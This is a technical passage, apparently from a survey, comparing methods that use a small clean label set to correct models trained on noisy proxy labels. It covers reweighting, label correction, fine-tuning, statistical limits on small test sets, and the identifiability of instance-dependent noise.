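| No correction, then fine-tuning | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
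| Learning to reweight | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |
| *Clean images available* | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

With random errors on CIFAR-10, random weights achieve 95% of the improvement without any clean labels. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights make it harder for the network to overfit. Random weights help much less in the background columns, where the errors go to one class. Those columns are the better guide to what the clean labels contribute, because most proxies err mainly in one direction.

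The method also needs few clean labels. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, using only 15 clean images lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and using more than 100 didn't raise it further. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 to match reweighting. But in Hiranandani and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and Adult, learning to reweight did worse than tuning one weight per class on the finished model.

### Choosing a few weight parameters by their results

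A developer can also restrict the weights to a simple formula and search for the version that gives the best model. Zhao, Milani Fard and colleagues (2019), in *Metric-Optimized Example Weights*, use

w(x, y) = c · π(y) · σ(z(x, y) · α).

The function z compresses an example's input and label into a few numbers, α is a list of coefficients of the same length, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The factor π(y) adjusts for how common each label is, and c keeps the overall scale fixed. Only α depends on the search:

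1. Train a separate model for each of 20 candidate values of α.
2. Score every model on the clean set, using whatever metric matters.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score from α, and use it to pick 20 new candidates.
4. Repeat for ten rounds and keep the best of the 200 models.

The metric can be a black box, because the search uses only its value. In the theoretical analysis, the gap between the chosen weights and the best available ones shrinks roughly as √(d/N), where d is the number of coefficients in α and N is the number of clean examples. Doubling the number of coefficients therefore requires about twice as many clean labels to keep the gap the same.

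One of the tests is a real proxy problem. An internet company had 62,000 web pages that raters had marked only as high or low quality, and it later collected finer scores between 0 and 1. The goal was to pick the best 40% of pages by the finer score. With 10,000 finely scored pages as the clean set, reweighting raised the average quality of the chosen pages from 0.7113 to 0.7176. The gain is small but well outside the margin of error of 0.0004. Since the share of pages chosen was fixed, the gain had to come from a better ranking.

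Reweighting can be combined with post-shifting. Zhao and colleagues used data about crime in 1,994 American communities and set separate thresholds for four groups of communities to make their false-positive rates similar. Adding learned weights, with 500 validation examples, raised accuracy from 79.12% to 79.95% and reduced the largest difference in false-positive rates from 12.26 to 10.06 points. But in a test on handwritten digits, the benefit of weighting shrank as the network grew. A small model can't avoid some errors, and the weights influence which ones it makes, but a larger model makes fewer errors, so the weights have less effect.

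### Re-estimating weights as the features change

Estimating the importance ratio directly is hard for images, because almost every image is unique. A network's internal features make images easier to compare, but training on wrong labels distorts those features. The developer therefore needs good features to estimate the weights, but can't learn good features without good weights. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, call this a circular dependency and deal with it by alternating between estimating the weights and learning the features.

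*Dynamic importance weighting* calculates the current network's loss on every example in a noisy batch and a clean batch. It then chooses weights that make the distribution of losses in the noisy batch match that of the clean batch, and uses those weights to update the network. If high losses are common among the noisy examples but rare among the clean ones, noisy examples with high losses get low weights. The method uses the updated network to calculate new weights for the next batch.

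They compared versions of the method using 1,000 clean images and 40% random errors:

| Basis for the weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 44.3% | 10.6% |
| Losses from a network trained beforehand, weights fixed | 76.4% | 47.4% |
| Losses from the current network, weights updated | 80.4% | 53.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing losses instead of raw images, and updating the weights adds another 4 to 6 points. But a mislabelled easy case and a correctly labelled hard case can have the same loss, and the method then cannot distinguish them.

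### Closed-loop label correction

A low weight limits the harm from a wrong label, but it also wastes the example. Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, replace the labels instead. To learn how to turn noisy labels into true ones, they need examples with both, but the clean set has only true labels. They solve this by simulating the noisy ones:

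1. Train a network with two outputs that share the same features. One learns the current corrected labels (at first, the noisy labels themselves), and the other learns the original noisy labels.
2. Run the second output on the clean images, which gives the probability of each noisy label for each image.
3. On 80% of the clean set, train a small correction network to predict the true label from these probabilities and the image's features.
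4. Apply the correction network to the noisy training set.
5. Form new labels by averaging the original labels with all the corrections made so far. The remaining 20% of the clean set determines how much each one counts.
6. Continue training on the new labels, and repeat the correction every five epochs.

Averaging limits the damage from a bad correction. Lin and colleagues prove that the best possible average is at least as accurate, in expected loss, as the best single set of labels in it. In practice, the method has to estimate that average from a few held-out images. Averaging still raised accuracy from 43.9% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 clean images and 40% random errors.

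The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the end of training, with 40% of labels wrong. MW-Net learns a function that turns an example's loss into a weight, and L2B learns how to combine each given label with the network's prediction.

| Method | 5,000 clean, random | 5,000 clean, case-dependent | 1,000 clean, random | 1,000 clean, case-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 45.8% | 40.1% | 48.1% | 41.4% |
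| Transition matrix of Kye and colleagues | 43.7% | 45.8% | 42.0% | 43.1% |
| MW-Net | 48.6% | 40.9% | 48.5% | 42.1% |
| L2B | 54.4% | 59.6% | 53.1% | 58.8% |
| Closed-loop correction | 62.4% | 63.6% | 58.5% | 55.4% |

Closed-loop correction is clearly best with 5,000 clean images, but with only 1,000, L2B does better on case-dependent errors. The advantage of closed-loop correction also depends partly on when training stops. With 1,000 clean images and random errors, it reached 61.7% at its best epoch, while MW-Net and uncorrected training both peaked at 63.7% before declining.

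On the shopping images of Clothing1M, closed-loop correction scored 80.2% with the full clean set and 78.2% with a tenth of it, compared with 69.2% for uncorrected training. Patrini and colleagues had already reached 80.4% in 2016 by fine-tuning a forward-corrected network on the human labels, so the more elaborate closed-loop method may bring no benefit when a developer has tens of thousands of clean labels.

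### Cost and overfitting to the clean set

Learning to reweight takes about three times as long as ordinary training, because every step includes a trial update and a derivative through it. Zhao and colleagues' search trains 200 models, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Newer methods need less time or memory. On Clothing1M, closed-loop correction took 0.55 hours per epoch, against 3.47 for L2B, because it trains the correction separately. *BROS* (2026) reduces memory use by working in randomly chosen subspaces of the parameters. In a reweighting test on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 clean images, its memory use peaked at 6.42 GB, and it was more accurate than three methods that use the full parameter space, which each needed more than 23 GB.

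Overfitting is a more serious concern. Fang and colleagues argue that learning to reweight may overfit the small clean set because it chooses weights only to lower the loss on that set, without correct weights as a target. They tested this on clothing images in which some classes were 100 times rarer than others, so the correct weights were known. With ten clean images per class, the average error in the weights was 1.66 for learning to reweight and 0.45 for dynamic importance weighting. Learning to reweight was also less accurate (82.0%) than no weighting (83.5%).

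A defender can reply that reweighting is much safer than training on the clean set alone, because every update has to come from the noisy examples. In Ren and colleagues' tests with 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, reweighting reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 46.6% for training on the clean images alone. Using only a few weight parameters also helps. When Zhao and colleagues searched 1,000 models instead of 100 on a wine price dataset, the gap between validation and test results did not widen, though their validation set was large, with 12,000 examples.

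Theory gives little reason to trust reweighting when the clean set is small. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) applies reweighting to language models that learn from people's choices between two answers. It proves that the best weights recover the model that clean labels would have produced, but the proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit each case separately. With real data, a developer should keep some clean labels out of the reweighting and use them to test the final model.

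### Weights that fade in large networks

Example weights matter when a model can't fit every example, because they affect which ones it gets wrong. A large network can fit them all, so the weights may not matter. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the share of images classified as dogs no longer depended on them in any clear way. The same happened when 5% of the labels were wrong.

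Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal explanation. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training mainly increases its *margins*, the distances of the examples from the boundary on the correct side. With the usual loss, a linear classifier approaches the boundary that maximizes the smallest margin. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and duplicates do not move that boundary.

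Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the shape of the loss. The usual loss shrinks exponentially as the margin z grows. If a linear model can fit two examples independently, and their weights are 64 and 1, then under an exponential loss the first margin ends up larger by ln 64 ≈ 4.2, which becomes negligible as both margins grow. Under a loss that shrinks like 1/z, the first margin ends up four times as large as the second, however long training lasts. Weighted networks were up to 9% more accurate with the paper's slower-shrinking loss than with the usual one.

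Those tests involved rare classes and groups, not wrong labels. A network trained with the new loss can still fit every wrong label, and the weights then affect only how much each error influences the predictions for similar cases. Penalising large parameters (*L2 regularisation*) also restores some of the weights' effect, as Byrd and Lipton found and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirmed. But the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which the developer also has to choose.

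Fading probably explains part of MW-Net's decline in Lin and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors and 5,000 clean images, its accuracy peaked at 88.0% and ended at 72.6%, barely above the 71.3% of uncorrected training. Learning to reweight is partly protected because it clips many weights to exactly zero, which removes those examples from the training step. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples, unlike giving them small weights, has a lasting effect on predictions. In Ren and colleagues' test with background errors, the reweighted network's accuracy held steady to the end of training, while the uncorrected network's fell. If a method leaves every weight above zero, developers can instead stop training early, using held-out clean labels to decide when.

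## The case for fine-tuning on the clean labels

A developer who uses clean labels only to choose weights or decide when to stop training never trains the model on them. Supporters of fine-tuning consider this a waste. They treat training on the proxy labels as a form of pre-training that teaches the model a rough version of the task, then use the clean labels to teach it the real one. Fine-tuning can change every part of a model, so it can change how the model ranks cases, which a new threshold cannot do. It also doesn't require a theory of how the proxy goes wrong.

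### Direct training on the validation set

The best-known argument for this view comes from research on *weak supervision*, where developers label text automatically with simple rules, such as marking a review "positive" if it contains certain words. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) noticed that methods advertised as needing only weak labels also relied on clean validation sets, often with thousands of examples. They tested training a model directly on those examples instead.

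They used eight English datasets. Four involve classifying whole texts: news topics (AGNews), reviews (IMDb and Yelp) and types of question (TREC). SemEval and ChemProt ask how two things mentioned in a text are related, and CoNLL-03 and OntoNotes ask which words are names. The researchers compared five ways of using the weak labels, all starting from the same pre-trained language model, RoBERTa-base:

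- plain fine-tuning on the weak labels
- learning to reweight, the method of Ren and colleagues from the previous section
- MLC, which uses clean examples to learn how to correct the weak labels
- BOND, in which the model also learns from its own predictions
- COSINE, which adds to this a term that makes the model's internal features more robust to noise.

With the full validation sets, all five methods were more accurate than the weak labels, but fine-tuning directly on the validation set beat them in almost every case. When the clean labels were removed and settings were chosen with weak labels instead, the methods that could still run did no better than with random settings and barely improved on the weak labels.

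The researchers then shrank the clean set. COSINE, one of the strongest methods, used the clean examples to choose its settings, while the fine-tuned models trained on them with fixed settings.

| Dataset | Clean examples at which fine-tuning overtook COSINE |
|---|---|
| IMDb, Yelp, TREC | about 10 per class |
| AGNews | about 20 per class, with one type of fine-tuning |
| SemEval, ChemProt | usually 10 to 20 per class |
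| CoNLL-03 | 50 sentences |
| OntoNotes | 400 sentences |

Ten examples per class is only 20 labelled reviews, or 60 labelled questions on TREC. Even the 400 sentences for OntoNotes were 0.3% as many as the weakly labelled sentences COSINE used. COSINE did better than fine-tuning on the clean labels only when there were fewer than about five of them per class.

### Weak labels first, clean labels second

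A developer with both weak and clean labels can train a model on the weak ones and then continue on the clean ones. Zhu, Shen and colleagues also tested this approach, using plain fine-tuning, learning to reweight or COSINE for the first stage. Plain fine-tuning gained the most from the second stage and then matched or beat the other two on every task, with much less computation. Learning to reweight gained less, and its scores fell on Yelp and OntoNotes. The researchers suggest that it had already extracted most of the useful information from the clean examples when it weighted the weakly labelled ones.

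The weak labels helped little once a small number of clean labels were available. With 50 clean examples per class, or 500 clean sentences for the naming tasks, training on the weak labels before the clean ones improved the result by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

Pre-training explains part of this. The researchers repeated the weak-label stage with versions of RoBERTa pre-trained on only 1 million or 10 million words, compared with 100 billion for the original. With little pre-training, the model fitted the weak labels' mistakes faster than it learned the true pattern. Early in training, the original model matched the true labels more often than the weak ones, even though it was trained only on the weak ones. Pre-training had given it enough information about language to learn a sensible reading of the task more readily than a crude keyword rule. A model of hospital records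 may start with no comparable information about which patients are ill, so these results may not carry over to it.

Clean examples help most when they contradict the proxy. Zhu, Shen and colleagues varied the share of clean examples whose weak label was also correct, and found that about 50% worked best and that the model's accuracy dropped substantially above 70%. In a random sample, this share is the proxy's accuracy. If a proxy is right 90% of the time, only about 20 of 200 clean labels will contradict it. A developer could look for more contradictions, but the sample would then no longer represent the population, and error rates and thresholds estimated from it would be misleading.

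### Tasks with more classes

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the older datasets were too easy. They measured the *crossover point*, the number of clean labels at which training on clean labels alone does as well as the better of two alternatives, training on weak labels only or on weak labels followed by clean ones. On four of six older datasets it was below 200, in line with the 2023 results.

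The results were different on their new tasks. Banking77 sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 types, and Amazon31 sorts product reviews into 31 categories. On both, the crossover point was above 1,000 clean labels. Claude9 involves identifying which sentences in terms of service are unfair to consumers, and in what way. It had no crossover point, even when all 200 clean labels in the validation set were used. The crossover point also depended on the quality of the rules. On ChemProt, it rose when the rules also used the distance between the chemical and the protein in the text.

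The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. For Banking77, 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, close to the earlier figure of 10 to 20. In Claude9, more than 90% of sentences belong to one class, so 200 labels probably include fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. Developers should therefore count clean labels per class, especially for the rarest class that matters. The crossover points also leave out the labelled examples that the rule writers studied first (250 for Amazon31 and 24 for Claude9).

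Neither paper gives a reason to skip the clean stage. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied how to divide a budget between the two kinds of label. Mallen and Belrose took weak labels from a small language model and trained a larger one, Llama-3 8B, on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. They assumed that a weak label costs a tenth as much as a clean one and counted validation labels as part of the budget.

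| Budget (price of one clean label = 1) | Best share of labels to make weak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | all | 70% |
| 257 | about 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | about 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | none | 87% |

At a budget of 257, the best mixture was somewhat over 1,000 weak labels and a little over 100 clean ones. Choosing the clean examples that the model was least certain about after training on the weak labels raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at that budget, but made no difference at a budget of 1,025. With a large budget, weak labels were not worth buying even at a tenth of the price of clean ones.

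Larger models seem to need fewer clean labels. On a set of exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 clean examples did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, though Mallen and Belrose caution that its earlier training may have made this test unusually easy. The trend strengthens the case for fine-tuning as models improve, at least on tasks the model already understands, but it is little evidence about quantities the model has never learned to predict.

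### How much a small clean set can measure

Twenty clean labels may be enough to improve a model, but showing that it has improved takes many more. If a model's accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n random cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy with 200 clean labels, that is √(0.16/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either way, so the developer cannot tell an accuracy of 80% from one of 83%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 1,600 labels.

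Comparing two models on the same cases is more precise, because only the cases that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If these make up a share g of all cases and the true difference is D, the standard error of the difference measured on n labeled cases is √((g − D²)/n). Suppose a repair adds 2 points of accuracy and exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of cases. With 200 labels, the standard error is 2.2 points, which is larger than the gain. The gain is twice its standard error at about 1,000 labels.

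The problem is worse for rare classes. If 5% of patients need extra care, 200 random records contain about ten of them. A recall of 80% measured on ten patients has a standard error of 12.6 points.

Trying many repairs on the same labels also exaggerates the accuracy of the best one. If 20 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and independent measurement errors, the best will appear to score about 85% on 200 labels. Real models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. This is one reason to prefer methods with few settings, and Zhu, Shen and colleagues were right to fix theirs in advance.

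Labels used for training also cannot fairly test the trained model. If a developer divides 200 labels equally between training and testing, the standard error of a measured accuracy of 80% rises to 4 points. In cross-validation, the developer splits the labels into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once for testing. This uses the labels more efficiently but still provides only 200 test cases. *Weaker Than You Think* could detect the benefit of a few dozen clean labels because its test sets contained 500 to 23,000 examples. A developer with a real proxy problem would rarely have that many test examples.

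A developer with 200 labels therefore has to rely partly on assumptions about the proxy's errors. Several theoretical results identify assumptions under which a small clean set is enough.

### Bastani's two-step estimator

Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, considers a proxy that is wrong in only a few respects. One of her examples is hotel recommendation, where a travel website wants to predict bookings but has far more data on clicks. Customers click on expensive hotels that they will not book. Apart from price, mostly the same features predict clicks and bookings.

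In her basic model, each outcome is a weighted sum of d input features plus random noise. Let β be the list of coefficients for the true outcome and β̃ the list for the proxy. The difference, δ = β − β̃, is *sparse* if only s of its d entries are not zero, with s much smaller than d. Neither β nor β̃ has to be sparse itself. The estimator has two steps:

1. Fit β̃ to the proxy data by ordinary least squares.
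2. On the clean data, choose β to minimise (average squared error) + λ · Σ|β_j − β̃_j|.

The second term penalises every departure from the proxy model. A penalty on absolute values (the LASSO) sets small differences to exactly zero, so a coefficient changes from its proxy value only if the clean data give strong enough evidence against that value. The developer chooses λ by cross-validation.

Suppose, for example, that the features are standardised and uncorrelated, and λ = 0.6. The penalty then shrinks each difference between the click and booking coefficients by 0.3 and sets any smaller difference to zero. If the coefficient on price is −0.2 for clicks and −0.9 in a fit to the clean bookings alone, the difference shrinks from −0.7 to −0.4. The final coefficient is −0.6, which moves expensive hotels down the ranking. If the coefficient on star rating is 0.5 for clicks and 0.6 for bookings,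 the difference is only 0.1, so the coefficient stays at 0.5.

Bastani compares the coefficient error of different methods. In the table, n is the number of clean examples and σ is the amount of noise in the true outcome. The entries leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Error in the coefficients |
|---|---|
| Clean data only, least squares | at least dσ/√n |
| Proxy data only | at least the total size of δ, however much proxy data there is |
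| Averaging the two models | at least the smaller of the two errors above |
| Training on both, with extra weight on clean examples | at least the smaller of the two errors above |
| Two-step estimator | at most sσ/√n, plus a term that shrinks as proxy data accumulates |

Averaging and weighting are popular with data scientists, but Bastani proves that they improve on the better of the two simple models by at most a constant factor. Weighting here means giving all clean examples one weight and all proxy examples another, unlike the methods in the previous section. To reach a given accuracy, averaging and weighting need a number of clean examples proportional to d², while the two-step estimator needs a number proportional to s². With 100 features, five of which behave differently, d² is 10,000 and s² is 25, although a squared logarithmic factor reduces the two-step estimator's advantage. The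 two-step estimator also needs plentiful proxy data, since noise in β̃ carries over into the second step.

The sparsity assumption matters in practice. In a simulation with 100 features, 1,000 proxy examples and 150 clean ones, the two-step estimator performed almost as well as a method given the exact δ when δ was sparse. When every coefficient differed, it was only slightly better than weighting.

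The hotel data fit the assumption well. Bastani had over 2.2 million records from the travel company Expedia, enough to estimate both models accurately, and price was the only feature on which they differed much. She then pretended to have only 10,000 records, in which bookings were about a tenth as common as clicks. The two-step estimator closed half the gap in AUC between the best alternative and a model trained on all the bookings. It identified price as a source of error in about 70% of trials.

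In her medical example, a provider with 301 patients borrows a diabetes model from two larger ones with 980. All three use the same label, but their doctors record other conditions differently. The larger providers diagnosed obesity in 5.6% of patients and the smaller one in 0.9%, although patients' recorded body mass was similar. The two-step estimator again predicted best, and the coefficients it changed pointed to these differences in record-keeping.

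The health-cost algorithm is a harder case because its inputs excluded race. A correction would have to adjust the coefficients on inputs related to race and access to care, and it might need to change many of them slightly. A developer would need clean labels to find out whether δ was sparse.

### Four conditions for a small adapter

A related result concerns language models that learn from people's preferences between answers. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) examine when plentiful preferences from less expert raters reduce the number of expert preferences needed. They describe a model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The proxy policy is what the model would learn from unlimited proxy preferences, and the true policy is what it would learn from unlimited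 expert ones.

In their illustration, an experienced doctor represents the true policy and a student doctor represents the proxy. Two patients in their twenties, both students, report morning headaches in slightly different words. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers. The experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of something serious and orders a blood test. Each doctor gives a third patient, a 40-year-old teacher with fever, nausea and back pain, different advice from what they gave the first two. The student doctor is often wrong, but both doctors put the first two patients in one group and the third in another.

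The theory needs four conditions:

1. *Shared level sets.* Two prompts get the same distribution of responses from the true policy if and only if they get the same distribution from the proxy policy. The doctors group patients in the same way, even if they treat the groups differently.
2. *Image inclusion.* Every distribution of responses that the true policy uses for some prompt is one that the proxy policy uses for some prompt. The student knows all the right kinds of advice but may give them to the wrong patients.
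3. *Finite-dimensional encoding.* A short list of D numbers is enough to describe any distribution of responses that the policies use, and small changes in the numbers correspond to small changes in the distribution, and vice versa. Sensible medical advice is a tiny part of all possible text.
4. *Smoothness.* If the proxy policy treats two prompts almost alike, the true policy cannot treat them very differently. Formally, the change in the true response is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the proxy response.

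Under these conditions, the true policy is the proxy policy with one small function, an *adapter*, inserted in the middle. The developer first uses the proxy preferences to train an encoder, which turns a prompt into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into responses. The developer then freezes both and trains the adapter between them on the expert preferences. In the example, the adapter learns to replace "painkillers" with "blood test" for the group with morning headaches.

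The first condition is essential because an adapter cannot separate inputs that the proxy has merged. Suppose the student gives the same advice for morning and evening headaches, while the expert orders a blood test only for the morning ones. The adapter receives identical numbers for both patients, so it must give them the same advice, and at least one of them gets the wrong advice no matter how many expert labels the developer buys. The reverse case is less serious, because if the student separates two patients whom the expert treats alike, an adapter can give both the same answer.

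The same reasoning applies to any correction that uses only the proxy model's output. If two patients have the same predicted spending but different risks of illness, no function of predicted spending can distinguish them. Fine-tuning the whole network can, because changing the encoder can recover details that were lost in the proxy stage. But a small clean set is then no longer guaranteed to be enough.

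Zhu, De Souza and colleagues prove that, with the adapter, the number of expert preferences sufficient for an error of ε grows roughly as (1/ε²) · (c/ε)^D, where c depends on how smooth the functions are. Without proxy data, D is replaced by a much larger dimension D′, the number of values in a general-purpose representation of prompts. Halving the error multiplies the requirement by 2^(D+2), which is 32 when D is 3 but over 4 million when the dimension is 20, so even an adapter needs a very small D. Both formulas give numbers that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the true gap between training with and without proxy data could be narrower. The analysis also assumes that the first stage has learned its parts perfectly.

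The conditions are more useful for choosing raters than for checking a finished dataset. The researchers think student doctors could plausibly satisfy them, but not untrained crowd workers, who may miss the distinctions that matter. This suggests hiring proxy raters who notice the right details, even if they often draw the wrong conclusion. Preferences are also used to train reward models, and repairing those models raises further problems, which a later section covers.

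### Rates for class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, derive how fast errors shrink for the two main kinds of label noise. They assume a large set of n proxy-labelled examples and a small set of n₀ examples with both proxy and clean labels. Their method estimates the proxy posterior from the large set and the error rates a and b from the small one, which gives the corrected threshold (1 + a − b)/2. It then relabels the large set, marking cases well above the threshold positive and cases well below it negative. For cases near the threshold, the developer either asks an expert or draws random labels from the estimated true posterior, redrawn on each pass through the data. The developer then trains a final model on the relabelled set.

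Under class-conditional noise, the expected squared error in the estimates of a and b shrinks as 1/n₀, so twice as many clean labels halve it. Under instance-dependent noise, the bound on the largest squared error at any input shrinks only as

n₀^(−2p/((2p + k)(d + 1))),

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of inputs, p measures how smoothly the functions vary, and k measures their underlying complexity. With p = 2, k = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is about −0.06, and halving the bound takes over 90,000 times as many clean labels. This is a pessimistic guarantee, because it covers the worst-estimated input and any sufficiently smooth pattern of errors. Real patterns may be much easier to learn, but the theory can't promise it.

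Their simulations show the same difference, but smaller. The table gives the excess error (points above the lowest achievable error rate) with 5,000 proxy labels. The correction draws random labels for borderline cases, so it uses no further expert labels.

| Noise, inputs and clean labels | Clean only | Proxy only | Correction | All 5,000 labels clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional, 10 inputs, 500 clean | 13.8 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
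| Instance-dependent, 100 inputs, 1,000 clean | 15.6 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| Instance-dependent, 100 inputs, 2,000 clean | 8.6 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 |

With class-conditional noise, fine-tuning on 500 clean labels closed 89% of the gap between training on proxy labels and training on only clean labels. With instance-dependent noise, 1,000 clean labels closed 14% of the gap and 2,000 closed 46%. The first row also used a different number of inputs from the others, so the kind of noise does not account for the whole difference.

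A test on chest X-rays helps separate two things that clean labels can repair. Software had extracted the proxy labels from medical records, and radiologists who later checked them found that 12.6% were wrong. The researchers used about 18,700 images with proxy labels and 2,700 with checked labels. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
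|---|---|---|
| Clean labels only | 0.815 | 0.504 |
| Proxy labels only | 0.863 | 0.373 |
| Correction, random labels for borderline cases | 0.860 | 0.565 |
| Correction, expert labels for borderline cases | 0.867 | 0.572 |
| All labels clean | 0.870 | 0.574 |

The model trained on proxy labels ranked the X-rays almost as well as one trained entirely on clean labels, but it used a poor cut-off. The correction that used no extra expert labels left the ranking about the same but greatly improved the F1 score, so tuning the cut-off might have achieved much of that gain. Training on 2,700 clean labels alone gave a clearly worse ranking. Zhu, Zhang and Ren did not test the strongest form of fine-tuning, which would start from the proxy-trained model and continue training on the clean labels.

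### Fine-tuning or post-shifting

The choice between fine-tuning and a post-shift depends on the size of the clean set relative to the complexity of the proxy's errors. If the proxy mainly gets the overall rate wrong, as in the X-ray data, one threshold can correct most of the error, and a few hundred labels can be enough to set it. If the errors differ between a few known groups, the developer needs a threshold for each, and the number of labels required grows as the cube of the number of groups under the bound of Hiranandani and colleagues. If the proxy is wrong about a few features, a penalised update like Bastani's is a better use of the same labels because it can also correct the ranking. Fine-tuning the whole model is the most flexible option, but it has the greatest need for either many clean labels or a model that is already good at the task.

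The experiments of Hiranandani and colleagues fit this pattern. Fine-tuning on 1,000 clean labels nearly matched their post-shift method on CIFAR-10, but fine-tuning on about 350 did worse than no correction on Adult.

A hospital with 300 reviewed records could start by tuning a threshold, then use cross-validation to check whether a penalised update improves the AUC by more than its standard error. With 20,000 reviewed records, it could fine-tune the whole model and still keep 2,000 for testing. An accuracy near 80% would then have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

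## Whether the proxy's errors depend on the individual case

A hospital with a few hundred reviewed records can estimate one pair of error rates well, but not a separate pair for every kind of patient. More proxy labels do not fill the gap. Under instance-dependent noise, the equation linking the two posteriors has its own a and b at every input. Proxy labels reveal only the proxy posterior, which leaves one equation with three unknowns: the true posterior and the two error rates. Suppose 40% of the patients with a certain kind of record have high spending. Each row below explains that figure equally well:

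| True posterior | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | yes |
| 1 | any value | 0.6 | yes |

A million more records would make the 40% more precise but would not help us choose between the rows. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. The true posterior is not identifiable here. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) makes the same point about the transition matrix T(x), which is not identifiable without some constraint on how it varies with x.

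Under class-conditional noise, the proxy has one error rate for each of the two true classes, and these rates are the same for every input. A few inputs whose true class is practically certain are therefore enough to estimate the rates for all the others. When the rates vary between inputs, such an input can be used to estimate only its own error rate.

Limits on the error rates narrow the range of possible true posteriors. If a is at most 0.05 and b is between 0.2 and 0.4, a proxy posterior of 0.4 implies a true posterior between 0.47 and 0.67, which still leaves the answer open. Diochnos describes two standard assumptions of this kind. Under *Massart noise*, the chance of a flip varies between inputs but stays below a ceiling under one half. Under *Tsybakov noise*, that chance can approach one half, but only for a limited share of inputs. If flips at each input are also equally likely for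 both classes, a proxy posterior of 0.4 implies a true posterior between 0 and 0.4, so the answer is "no" even though the exact probability remains unknown.

### Several independent labels per case

*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) proves that three proxy labels per case are enough to identify T(x), and that fewer are not enough in general. The labels must have the same error rates and be independent of one another given the input and the true label. Each must also carry some information, which for a yes-or-no label means that a + b is not exactly 1.

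With two classes, the reason is that there are three unknowns, and each additional independent label adds one known probability. The next table shows two invented explanations for the same kind of case.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| False-positive rate a | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| False-negative rate b | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance that one label is positive | 40% | 40% |
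| Chance that two labels are both positive | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that three labels are all positive | 11.2% | 12.4% |

They differ only in the last row, and the difference is small. Nearly 3,000 similar cases with three labels each would be needed for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The theorem therefore describes what could be determined with unlimited data, and a real project may need a great many labels to determine it.

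Independence is also hard to achieve. Three annotators can label an image separately, but a patient has only one total for next year's spending. Three different measures of health-care use would not help much, because a patient who lives far from a clinic is likely to score low on all of them. Several models could produce the extra labels, but Liu and colleagues warn that similar models are likely to make dependent errors.

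Neighbouring cases can sometimes stand in for repeated labels. If a case and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label and the same error rates, their three proxy labels work like three labels for one case. In earlier experiments that Liu and colleagues cite, more than 99% of examples had the same true label as their two nearest neighbours when the features came from a network trained on clean labels, and around 80% did when the features were learned from noisy labels. The shared-label condition suits clear photographs better than medical forecasts, because three patients who each have a 50% chance of serious illness will all have the same outcome only a quarter of the time.

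### Constant errors within groups or parts

A developer can also assume that the error rates are constant within groups. If the groups are known, each can be treated as a separate class-conditional problem, as with the group-specific weights in the section on post-shifting. Liu and colleagues prove that one proxy label per case then identifies a group's matrix of error rates, provided the inputs include enough informative features that are independent of one another given the true class. These features substitute for additional proxy labels. It is enough to have as many of them as there are classes, so two are enough for a yes-or-no label.

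When the groups are hidden, the number of features that suffices rises to 2GK − 1 for G groups and K classes, or 39 for ten groups and a yes-or-no label. Ignoring the groups can also produce wrong estimates. If spending misses 20% of the seriously ill in one group and 40% in another, a single estimate of 30% is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

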